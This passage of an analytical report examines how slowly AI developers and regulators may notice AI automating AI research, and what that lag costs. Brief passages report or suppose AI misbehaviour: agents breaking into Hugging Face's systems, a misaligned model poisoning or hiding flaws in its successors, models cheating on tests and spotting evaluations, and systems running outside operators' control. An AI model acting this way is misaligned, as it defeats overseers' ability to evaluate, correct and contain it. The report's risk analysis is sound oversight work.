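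New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December 2025 and requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. An unnoticed capability is unlikely to lead to an incident report until something goes wrong.

Whether the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment is unsettled, and Pistillo sets out the arguments on each side. The Act applies to companies that put AI systems into service, which could include service for their own staff, and it can apply where people in the EU use a system's output. But it exempts systems and models developed and put into service for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development", as well as research, testing and development done before a system reaches the market or enters service.

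A model used only to help build the next one looks like a good candidate for the research exemption. A model that also drafts contracts for the legal department, or that the company plans to sell, does not have research as its sole purpose. The company could then claim the other exemption by arguing that everything before the launch was development. How regulators interpret these clauses will determine whether the Act covers the months in which a missed capability would first have an effect.

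The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is a little more specific. Its safety chapter lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk, and Pistillo finds in it an indirect reference to deploying models internally to automate that research.

Chan and colleagues conclude that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover internal AI research or don't specify what companies should measure and report. They cite the California and New York laws, the EU code, Pistillo's analysis and Kwon and Casper's *Internal deployment gaps in AI regulation* (January 2026). The two problems need different remedies. If a law doesn't cover internal research, a company may tell the regulator nothing. If the law covers it but names no indicators, the company can comply with a general description like those OpenAI and Google gave METR, and the regulator still can't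 see a trend.

### What the company can take back

Suppose a developer finds out in September that a model its staff have used since June can do research unaided. Some of what happened over the summer is fairly easy to reverse.

The company can withdraw the model within days if every copy runs on machines it controls. OpenAI has shown that a large developer can stop work at short notice. After its agents broke into the systems of the AI model host Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI imposed a two-week pause on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its latest models intended for release.

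Withdrawing one model may do little to slow the research as a whole. In August, OpenAI confined GPT-6 Astra to more secure research environments because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week, but increases for other models made up about 85% of the loss. Those figures imply that the total fell by about 2%. Likewise, if the developer in the example withdrew its June model, the previous model could keep most of the work going on the same chips.

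Code takes longer to deal with. At Anthropic's reported rate, each engineer merges about as much code in three months as in two years at the 2024 pace, so people could not quickly reread it all. Anthropic already expects human review to become the bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than people can check it. It uses an automated reviewer, which it calculated would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is useful for everyday quality but far from enough to show that a suspect codebase is safe, particularly if the reviewer is the model under suspicion. The surer method is to go back to the June version and redo the work. The company could lose a whole summer's output, which would be serious but survivable.

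### Human skills

Chan and colleagues warn that people who participate less in AI research could lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find and fix problems. To regain that expertise, a company would need to have staff do the work by hand again or hire people who still can, and either might take months or years.

Work habits appear to have changed. OpenAI reports falling traffic on one of the main channels where its researchers ask other teams for technical help. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting saw attendance drop, and one stopped holding them. Anthropic studied its own engineers and found that some worked less with colleagues as they worked more with AI. Anthropic quotes one employee who had not written any code for about five months, and another who described days when everything breaks "and I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

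This is evidence that people practise less, not that they have lost the skill. A researcher who no longer goes to office hours may be getting good answers faster. An engineer with ten years' experience could probably write code again after a few weeks. Recent hires who never learned to work without AI would be much harder to train, since somebody would have to teach them and the teachers would be out of practice too. Losing these skills would also lengthen the detection lag, because experienced people are the most likely to notice that a model's work has become surprisingly good.

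### Successors trained with the model's help

By September the June model may have written training code for the next model, produced some of its training data and helped to test it. If the June model was only better than its assessors thought, the successor is a stronger model that the company can decide not to use. The situation is worse if the June model also had aims its developers did not intend. Chan and colleagues raise the possibility that such a model could "poison" its successors. Anthropic, quoted in The Decoder, has a related worry that under fully automated development, occasional flaws in models' aims could build on one another, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them".

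To undo this, the company would have to find out which data, code and decisions came from the June model, replace them and train the successor again. Without good records, it would have to go back to the last model it trusted. Chan and colleagues say today's large training runs last up to three months or more, so replacing one generation could take that long. If the successor had already helped to build a third model, the company would have to replace that model too.

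OpenAI's statement about agents helping to train and evaluate future models shows that a route for poisoning a successor exists. Chan and colleagues present the poisoning as a risk, not as something that has already happened. The damage is reversible in principle as long as the company has a trusted model to return to and knows that it needs to. If the successor concealed the flaw, the company would not know that it needed to go back.

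### Research insights

Once a company's staff know a better training method, the company can decide not to use it but can't make them forget it. It also can't control what rivals do if they learn of it. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, sceptics of secrecy listed several ways rivals could learn of it, including staff changing jobs, spying, and other researchers discovering it independently.

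Anthropic's redactions show that developers take this seriously. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It would have had less reason to remove that information if it had expected to contain it after publication.

AI agents have started to produce research results. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a team of them an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000. Anthropic adds that people chose the problem and the scoring rules, and that the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

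The knowledge cannot be undone, but that does not make it harmful. This insight was about supervising AI, and it would be good for more people to know it. An insight does irreversible damage only when it makes dangerous models easier to build and has spread beyond the people who would hold back from using it. Until then, the company can still choose what to do with it.

### Stolen or leaked copies

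A trained model is a set of numbers, called weights, stored in files that anyone with access can copy. A developer can switch off a model that customers reach through its servers. If the weights were stolen, shutting the model down would mean finding and deleting every copy and confirming that none remained, which no company can do. The developer also couldn't update the stolen copies or stop the thief from removing the model's safety training.

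Meta meant to restrict its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, but within weeks of its release in early 2023, the weights were circulating on file-sharing networks. A model might also get out without anyone stealing it. Chan and colleagues warn that more capable systems could keep running outside their operators' infrastructure and form networks that are hard to contain.

Although the theft is permanent, the advantage it gives may be temporary. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 analysis by Edwards and Emberson that puts openly available models about four months behind the best closed ones. At that pace, anyone could download an equivalent of a stolen leading model within about four months. Four months of sole access could still be enough for a serious cyberattack, or for the thief to start its own automated research. But the harm comes mainly from what the thief does early on, and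 a thief with few chips can do less in that time.

### A lead that rivals want to match

If the June model has put its developer ahead, competitors will want to catch up, and the developer could not undo this just by holding back. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic argues that a pause by one company would only change who leads, and it has called for a way to pause AI development worldwide and verify that everyone has stopped.

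Field and colleagues heard concerns about such a lead in six interviews, and one former company researcher feared that whoever first automated AI research would gain permanent control over the field. The four-month gap suggests that leads have been short so far. A lead based on faster research could last longer, because the leader would keep advancing while others tried to catch up.

A missed capability might cause little of this. Rivals can't race to match an ability that the developer hasn't recognised, unless they infer it from the developer's products. A correct test result could make the race worse, because if the developer announced that its model can do AI research, every competitor would learn what is possible.

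### Are these harms only expensive?

A sceptic could reply that nearly everything on this list is expensive but very little of it is irreversible. That is right for the code, the human skills and most problems with successors, which a company with enough time and money could repair.

However, a developer loses time when it discovers the capability late. If each generation of models takes three months to train, a developer that finds out after three months has one successor to replace. After nine months it has three, and each helped to build the next. Redoing the work would be quicker the second time, since the company would keep some of what it had learned, but its rivals would keep advancing in the meantime. At some point the managers would decide that starting again would take too much time and money. The problem would then be irreversible in practice, even though repair remained technically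 possible.

The sceptic's better argument is that a miss counts only for harm that a correct result would have prevented. People would probably lose their skills faster if they knew how good the model was, because they would hand it more work. At OpenAI, a High finding leads to tighter security, which directly reduces the risk of theft, but the research continues, so the insights and the successors would still arrive. Only the halt that follows a Critical finding would prevent those too. So when a developer misses a High model, theft is the main irreversible harm it can attribute to the miss.

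Theft is also much less certain than lost time, which changes the calculation in the earlier example. In that example, a model had a 10% chance of having the capability, a miss caught in time caused a loss of 2, and holding back caused a loss of 1 but prevented the whole loss from a miss. Suppose now that a miss caught late usually causes a loss of 4, from months of rework, but sometimes leads to a theft that causes a loss of 100.

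| Chance that late recognition leads to theft | Average loss when recognition is late | Holding back is better if the chance of late recognition exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.8 | No level is high enough |
| 10% | 13.6 | 69% |
| 20% | 23.2 | 38% |

If the risk of theft is 5%, the developer should carry on even if it is sure to recognise the capability late, although a theft would be 25 times as bad as the usual rework. If the risk is 20%, a moderate chance of late recognition is enough to justify holding back. A developer that cut this risk from 20% to 5% by guarding its models better would no longer have to hold back, even if its tests did not improve.

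## How much does each month of delay cost if AI speeds up AI research?

If AI is speeding up its own development, later months bring more progress than earlier ones, so a developer that takes nine months to notice a capability may fall more than three times as far behind as one that takes three. How much further behind it falls depends on the returns to research effort, *r*, and on how long each improvement takes to feed into the next.

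### The feedback loop

Suppose a developer's models can do all of its research and cost about as much to run as today's models. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips alone could then do the work of between 2 million and 200 million researchers. If these automated researchers halve the computing power needed to run the models, the developer can run twice as many researchers on the same chips, and the larger workforce can look for the next improvement.

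Two things slow the loop down. Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling their number may not double what they find. Good ideas also get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, which produces a large gain but only once.

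Chan and colleagues describe the loop with an equation that economists use for innovation:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ.

*A* is software quality, which rises when developers need less computing power to train or run a system of a given ability. *E* is the effective amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how strongly extra labour speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. Once AI does all the research, *E* rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* becomes proportional to *A*^(λ − β). Growth therefore accelerates when λ is larger than β, or equivalently when *r* = λ/β is above 1.

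Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.39. Each time software quality doubles, the extra labour multiplies the growth rate by 2.64 and the scarcity of ideas divides it by 2.01. Growth is therefore 31% faster after each doubling, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next three take roughly 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start, so a year of progress at the original pace takes about five weeks.

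If *r* is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes as long as the last. If *r* is below 1, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the one before (23% longer if λ − β is −0.3, for example). Even if *r* starts above 1, it must eventually fall below 1 because software will run into physical limits, though nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

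Better software translates exactly into more research labour only when it reduces the compute needed to run models. When it reduces the compute needed to train them, the developer gets a more capable model rather than more copies of the old one. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion, but call this assumption "potentially questionable". It could be too cautious, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius.

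### Estimates of *r*

The figures for λ and β come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI. They counted papers in three subfields of AI as a measure of research effort and compared the growth in papers with the growth in software efficiency. Their central estimates of *r* lie between about 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are very wide:

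- For language models, the interval runs from 1.07 to 3.21.
- For computer vision, it runs from 0.73 to 2.09.
- For reinforcement learning, it runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

In two of the three subfields, the data are thus compatible with research slowing markedly after full automation. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average growth rate for software in each subfield, so they had to assume progress was constant.

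They also measured research effort using OpenAI's staff and its spending on computing power from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew at a continuous rate of about 0.85 a year and computing at about 1.3, while software efficiency in language models grew at about 1.1. If computing counts for two-thirds of research effort and staff for the rest, total effort grew at about 1.15, which puts *r* at 0.96. That is about half the 1.89 they got for language models by counting papers.

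Some known flaws in the estimates of *r* would make them too high. Computing power grew quickly during the years that the data cover, and some of the progress credited to software may have depended on that growth. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives much larger gains at high computing power than at low. If computing power stopped growing, the same research effort might achieve less.

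Other flaws may make the estimates of *r* too low. Most estimates leave out better scaffolding and improvements made after a model's initial training. Language-model research also draws on work from other fields and from universities, where staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than at the leading companies. Including those inputs would lower the estimated growth in total research effort, and the same progress from slower-growing effort means a higher *r*.

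The equation itself may fail at these speeds. Economists developed it for economies in which research grows by a few percent a year, and it puts no limit on how much work people can do in parallel. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish. The equation also ignores limits on computing power for experiments. Accounting for those limits would bring all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1, according to one of their calculations.

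Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress that *r* combines. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it gets from each unit of computing on those tasks. If only capability improves, the developer has to spread a fixed number of chips over more and more tasks. Efficiency gains alone don't speed up the tasks that still need people, so those tasks limit overall progress. A software-driven intelligence explosion therefore needs both to improve fast enough, with returns above 1 for each.

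Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli stresses that this is not a 49% probability of an explosion, because the simulations only reflect the spread of published evidence. The outcome depended most on the speed of efficiency progress. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

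On these estimates, *r* could easily be above or below 1. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the evidence then available as inconclusive but treats explosive growth as plausible enough to prepare for. In a note for METR (2026), two economists who had worked on a larger study of self-improvement list several ways an acceleration could fade. They do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

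### What a lag costs

Solving the equation with Chan and colleagues' numbers gives the progress that happens before anyone notices. During a detection lag of *L* months that begins at full automation, software quality doubles

−log₂(1 − 0.0526*L*) / 0.39 times.

The 0.0526 follows from the first doubling taking 4.5 months. The table compares this with progress that starts at the same pace and then stays steady or slows down.

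| Doublings of software quality during a lag of | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating (λ − β = 0.39, *r* about 1.39) | 0.64 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 11 |
| Steady (*r* = 1) | 0.58 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Slowing (λ − β = −0.3, *r* about 0.70) | 0.55 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.6 |

Over three months, it hardly matters which row is right, because accelerating research gets only about eight days further than steady research would. After a year it is seven months ahead, and after 18 months it is more than three years ahead. Accelerating research advances by 0.2 doublings in the first month of lag, 0.5 in the twelfth, and 2.6 in the eighteenth.

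The 18-month figure is the least reliable in the table. The equation predicts infinite software quality after 19 months, so it must stop being accurate at some point before then, and 11 doublings (a 1,900-fold improvement) may already be past that point. The result also depends heavily on *r*. At Tadepalli's 1.07, with β and the starting pace unchanged, an 18-month lag spans 3.8 doublings, barely more than with steady progress. At 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's central range, a three-month lag spans only 0.73 doublings, but a six-month lag spans 2.1, and the equation breaks down soon after eight months.

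Even if *r* is right, the timing may be wrong. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, which Ho and Whitfill consider unrealistic. Tadepalli's model caps λ at 1. Setting λ to 1 and keeping *r* at 1.39 reduces λ − β to 0.28. An 18-month lag then means losing 5.8 doublings instead of 11, and the pace of progress takes two years instead of 17 months to increase tenfold. So *r* determines whether research accelerates, but how soon the acceleration becomes dramatic depends on λ − β.

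These doublings cover only software progress. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that software accounts for half of recent AI progress and additional computing power for the other half. In the accelerating case, software improves 2.7 times as fast after a year as at the start. If computing power kept contributing at its old rate, AI as a whole would be improving about 1.9 times as fast as at the start.

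The table also assumes full automation, which no developer has reached. When people still do part of the research, better models expand only part of the workforce, so the loop is weaker. A developer that overlooked a partly capable research model today would probably lose an amount of progress closer to that in the steady row. Under OpenAI's rules, the miss causes this loss only if the model is Critical, because a High finding doesn't halt development.

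### When a response takes a fixed time

Faster research doesn't make boards or regulators act faster. Suppose a developer and its regulator need six months between recognising the capability and having an effective response in place. If they begin at the moment of full automation, software doubles 1.4 times during those six months. If they begin six months later, it doubles 2.3 times, and if they begin a year later, 7.2 times. With steady progress, it would double 1.2 times in every case. A plan designed for the model they found could be badly out of date by the time it takes effect.

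The same fixed delay uses up the time available to make a decision. Suppose irreversible harm becomes likely once software quality has doubled a certain number of times. Someone must recognise the capability at least six months before then. The percentages below are the chance of missing that deadline if recognition takes 5.1 months on average, as in the earlier example of a developer monitoring its monthly research pace.

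| Time left to recognise the capability | Harm after two doublings | Harm after four doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating | 1.9 months (68%) | 6.6 months (28%) |
| Steady | 4.3 months (43%) | 14.5 months (6%) |
| Slowing | 6.7 months (27%) | 26 months (under 1%) |

If harm comes after two doublings, acceleration brings it forward by only 2.3 months, from 10.3 to 7.9. But the response takes six months either way, so the time left for recognition falls by more than half. In the earlier decision example, holding back became the better choice when the chance of late recognition exceeded 44%. Here that chance is well above 44% in the accelerating case and just below it in the steady case, so a fairly small difference in pace can reverse the decision.

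Preparing the response in advance would help as much as noticing sooner. If the developer cut its response time from six months to two, it would have 5.9 months in the table's worst case to recognise the capability, and the chance of being too late would fall from 68% to 31%. Chan and colleagues similarly recommend that governments prepare measures beforehand and activate them as evidence comes in.

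Waiting for warning signs based on the pace of research would use up much of the available time. In the accelerating case, the pace reaches twice its starting level after 9.5 months, when software has doubled about 2.6 times. It reaches five times its starting level after 15.2 months, when software has doubled about six times. A developer that waited another three months to be sure the fivefold pace would last would see software double nearly six more times. OpenAI's fivefold sign uses 2024 as its baseline, so it would appear earlier if research had sped up before full automation.

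An accelerating process gets easier to notice as it grows. The 5.1-month average ignores this, so the table is somewhat too pessimistic about long lags. Acceleration helps detection less when harm comes after only two doublings, because the pace has risen by just 11% by the end of the 1.9 months.

### How long each generation takes

In Chan and colleagues' equation, every improvement reaches the automated researchers instantly. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines what happens when there is a delay. Ord defines the generation time as the time it takes to go around the feedback loop once, for example by designing, training and deploying a successor.

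If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of generations can fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability can't become infinite in a finite time, however large the gains are. Growth can still be faster than exponential. Ord argues that rapid growth without a vertical asymptote is the natural result once a model allows for the length of the loop.

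An asymptote requires generation times to shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite period. In a 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI takes two years to double computing speed. The faster computers then double it again in one year, then in six months, and so on, so the whole infinite series takes four years. If the generations instead took 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, the total would grow without limit and there would be no asymptote. Making each generation a bigger improvement doesn't remove this requirement, because a bigger improvement may take just as long to build. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improvement research, also warns that larger gains in one generation do not necessarily shorten the next.

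Training runs are the most obvious limit on how short the generation time can be, since a run can take three months or more. The next table uses Chan and colleagues' values for λ, β and the starting pace, but in it the automated workforce improves only when a new generation is ready.

| Doublings during a lag of | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvements reach the workforce instantly | 0.64 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 11 |
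| A new generation every month | 0.57 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| A new generation every three months | 0.49 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 4.1 |

With three-month generations, 4.1 doublings occur during an 18-month lag, not much more than the 3.5 from steady progress. Most of the 11 doublings calculated earlier therefore come from assuming instant feedback. Research still accelerates, since the sixth generation brings about twice as many doublings as the first, but slowly enough to give people more time to notice.

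Developers may be able to shorten the loop by improving an existing model with further training or better scaffolding, instead of training a new one from scratch. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson add that better algorithms have historically made training runs and experiments more efficient, so both could keep getting faster. Ord accepts that some loops are very short but doubts that they can achieve much alone. A model that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffolding would probably soon run out of improvements unless the underlying model also changed. Chan and colleagues say nobody has direct evidence of how far slow processes such as training would hold back research.

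Ord thinks an explosion could plausibly go through several phases. Progress would start at the pace of human researchers and accelerate as automation shortened the generation time. Once that time reached its minimum, growth would settle into a much faster but steady exponential, then level off as AI approached some limit. If so, a short detection lag does little harm only near the beginning. During a steady tenfold speed-up, which Ord considers dangerous even if it never accelerates further, a three-month lag would cover two and a half years of progress at the human pace.

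Ord also shows that nobody can tell from a limited period of growth whether it will become explosive without making strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. Measured returns above 1 are evidence for an explosion, but returns can rise or fall later. When returns are close to 1, small differences have large effects, and measurements of AI progress are too rough to detect them. A developer that waited for proof that *r* was above 1 might never get it. Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, which are much easier to measure and would show whether the loop was getting shorter.

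### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecast in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably exist at some point in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down substantially (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The term means roughly that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. That is close to the full automation in Chan and colleagues' equation, so on this forecast the lags in the tables could begin in 2027. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

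They extrapolated recent trends with a straight line or a simple curve and got dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, mostly without allowing for further speed-up from automation. They also kept only the simulations from their existing model of AI progress that matched their estimate of the present, with AI progress at 1.7 times its historical rate. The median date in those simulations was February 2027, and it moved later when the simulations also had to match a slower pace in May 2026.

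The estimate of 1.7 comes from METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. That finding influenced the new forecasts more than any other single factor, so an error in the measurement would affect much of the forecast. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent. They say their modelling may contain mistakes, but they doubt that any would change the main conclusions.

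The group has erred in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and later revised this to about 75%. In the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November.

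Such large revisions are a good reason not to rely on a particular month in 2027. The August forecast was wrong about the pace of research less than three months ahead, which is also a warning about detection. A developer that set its testing schedule by that forecast would have allowed itself more time than the same forecasters now think it has.

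## How long has it taken to notice in practice?

In practice, the detection lag consists of several delays, though this report has so far treated it as a single number. A capability appears during training. Testers try to elicit it, staff put the model to work, and someone measures how much faster research goes. The developer then reports its findings, outsiders review them, and people with authority decide whether to act. The early steps often overlap, because staff can use a model while testers are still working on it, but the later steps mostly happen one after another.

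### Where the time goes

Elicitation is slow when the existing tests are too easy. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on what the model could do, because it had not yet built harder tasks. It relied instead on the results looking roughly in line with the trend and on a little extra information from Anthropic. This approach can reveal a sudden leap, but it is poorly suited to detecting a steepening trend.

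Harder tests cost money as well as time. The July 2026 Axios article *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* describes a testing company that was asked for a tougher version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark. To build it responsibly, the company would have to buy details of unpublished software flaws, at up to $100,000 each. Tests of research ability don't need secret flaws, but they need problems that current models can't solve and experts to set and grade them. A former METR researcher told Axios that models also increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when they are being tested.

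Once staff are using a model, its effect on the pace of research takes a while to appear. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. The researcher sees that change at once, but benchmark scores can't reflect it until the extra experiments improve a later model. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous forum user guesses that better methods for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, take three to six months to show up.

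Asking staff is quicker, but it measures labour uplift instead. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

Anthropic said in February that it expected to publish a risk report every three to six months, so a speed-up that begins just after one report could go unreported for six months. Writing and checking a report add more time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of AI agents inside four companies, appeared on May 19, about two months after its observation period ended on March 16.

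The delay can be far longer if nobody is monitoring for the problem. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. This was not a hidden capability, but it happened at a company that publishes long reports on these risks.

Outside reviewers have little time and depend on the developer's goodwill. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before its release instead of weeks. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits. METR had ten business days of access to each of the two Claude models it reported on in September. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) asked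 whether AI had already dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research, but did not try to verify whether the company had met any threshold in its own policies.

The last step, acting, depends on what the developer has promised to do. According to METR, Anthropic said in February that it would have to make its risk reports more comprehensive if it became less confident that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research. Under such a rule, a late finding delays a more comprehensive report, which matters much less than delaying a halt in development.

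### Anthropic's threshold

The best-documented case of noticing a research speed-up comes from Anthropic in 2026. The company's safety policy contains a threshold for what it calls dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version in force since July as two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to be improving twice as fast as at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
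- AI's automation of research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

This wording should allow Anthropic to recognize a speedup sooner than OpenAI's fivefold indicator would, because that indicator requires several months of sustained progress. Anthropic can act when it expects a doubling, and AI only has to be a plausible cause of it. But the company has to know how fast its research went before AI was helping, and comparing against a faster historical period would make the speedup look smaller.

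The threshold for automated AI research is fairly new in its current form. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists the updated threshold among the policy changes since February. The February assessment addressed a different question, and the difference turned out to matter a good deal.

### The February report and METR's criticism

In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was far from being able to fully automate research. The model scored near the maximum on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

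The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. The most sceptical answer available was that this was unlikely, with a chance below 50%. Five people did not initially choose this answer, including one who had not directly answered the question. Anthropic contacted the five and afterwards reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold.

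METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* accepts Anthropic's conclusion but finds the evidence for it inadequate. Some of its objections are about the survey:

- Sixteen people is a small sample.
- The survey's title and its introduction told employees that Anthropic wanted to use it to rule the capability in or out, and a heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".
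- Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied a higher risk, which may have pushed the results in one direction.
- METR's own experiments had shown that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them.

The coarse answers would be a serious problem for anyone who gives a miss extra weight. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, a developer should act once the probability reaches 10%. Sixteen employees who each put the chance at 40% would all have ticked "below 50%", and the survey would have looked as reassuring as if they had each put it at 1%.

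METR's most important objection is to the question itself, because ruling out full automation doesn't rule out a dramatic speed-up. METR argued that progress could still become much faster if AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction. By October, METR had concluded that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, although AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself. A model could therefore have kept failing February's test during that speed-up.

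METR agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of evidence from outside the report. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the work, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that it had automated a dangerous field of research. The lack of reports is good evidence, but it is available only because Anthropic released the model and people had time to use it, so nobody can make the same check on a model that stays inside the company.

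The review also took so long that Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, by the time it was published. Neither the report nor the review covers that model. METR received Anthropic's supporting material on March 6, sent its list of disagreements on March 25, delivered the final text on April 27 and published in May. Part of the delay came from the process, since METR sent drafts to Anthropic for comment and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic did not veto or redact anything.

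### Early signs in the spring and summer

Some evidence of a faster pace was public well before Anthropic or its reviewers said much about a doubling. The Anthropic Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), the company's version of an index from Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic's published figures already showed in the spring that the score was rising 1.86 or 4.28 times as fast as before, depending on where the analyst placed the change in pace.

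That article also gives two reasons readers might have doubted the figures. Mythos Preview seemed to belong to a new and larger tier of models, so the jump could have come from extra computing power and might not have lasted. Anthropic might also have tuned its models to the benchmarks in its own index.

In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. It attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models are an improvement in the product that could have happened without AI doing any research. In July, Kwa (2026) used Anthropic's published figures on merged code to estimate that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagreed. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*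 had questioned a still larger claim.

Experts saw several hints and disagreed about all of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz thinks they should have been less surprised. That is easier to say in November, after several more models have confirmed the trend. Someone who raised the alarm in April would have relied on a single large jump, the kind of evidence that produces false alarms.

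### The August report

Anthropic published its next risk report, covering February to July, on August 14. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security specialist, notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence, because models had now reached the top of its best task-based tests too.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) says that, according to the report, AI had significantly sped up Anthropic's research but not yet doubled its pace. Anthropic also had an unreleased model, "Model 2", that appeared more powerful than its best public one. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was not slowing development broadly.

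The private version of the report, which METR read, was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just under two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

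The public sentence accurately stated Anthropic's best estimate. But a company that says the threshold hasn't been met whenever its best estimate is below two is in effect waiting until a crossing is more likely than not. That rule is right only if a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful. If crossing the threshold leads only to closer scrutiny and a fuller report, a false alarm does little harm, and the company should announce a possible crossing at a much lower probability. Anthropic would have done this if it had published its private wording.

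### What METR found in November

On November 5, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report. The review agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

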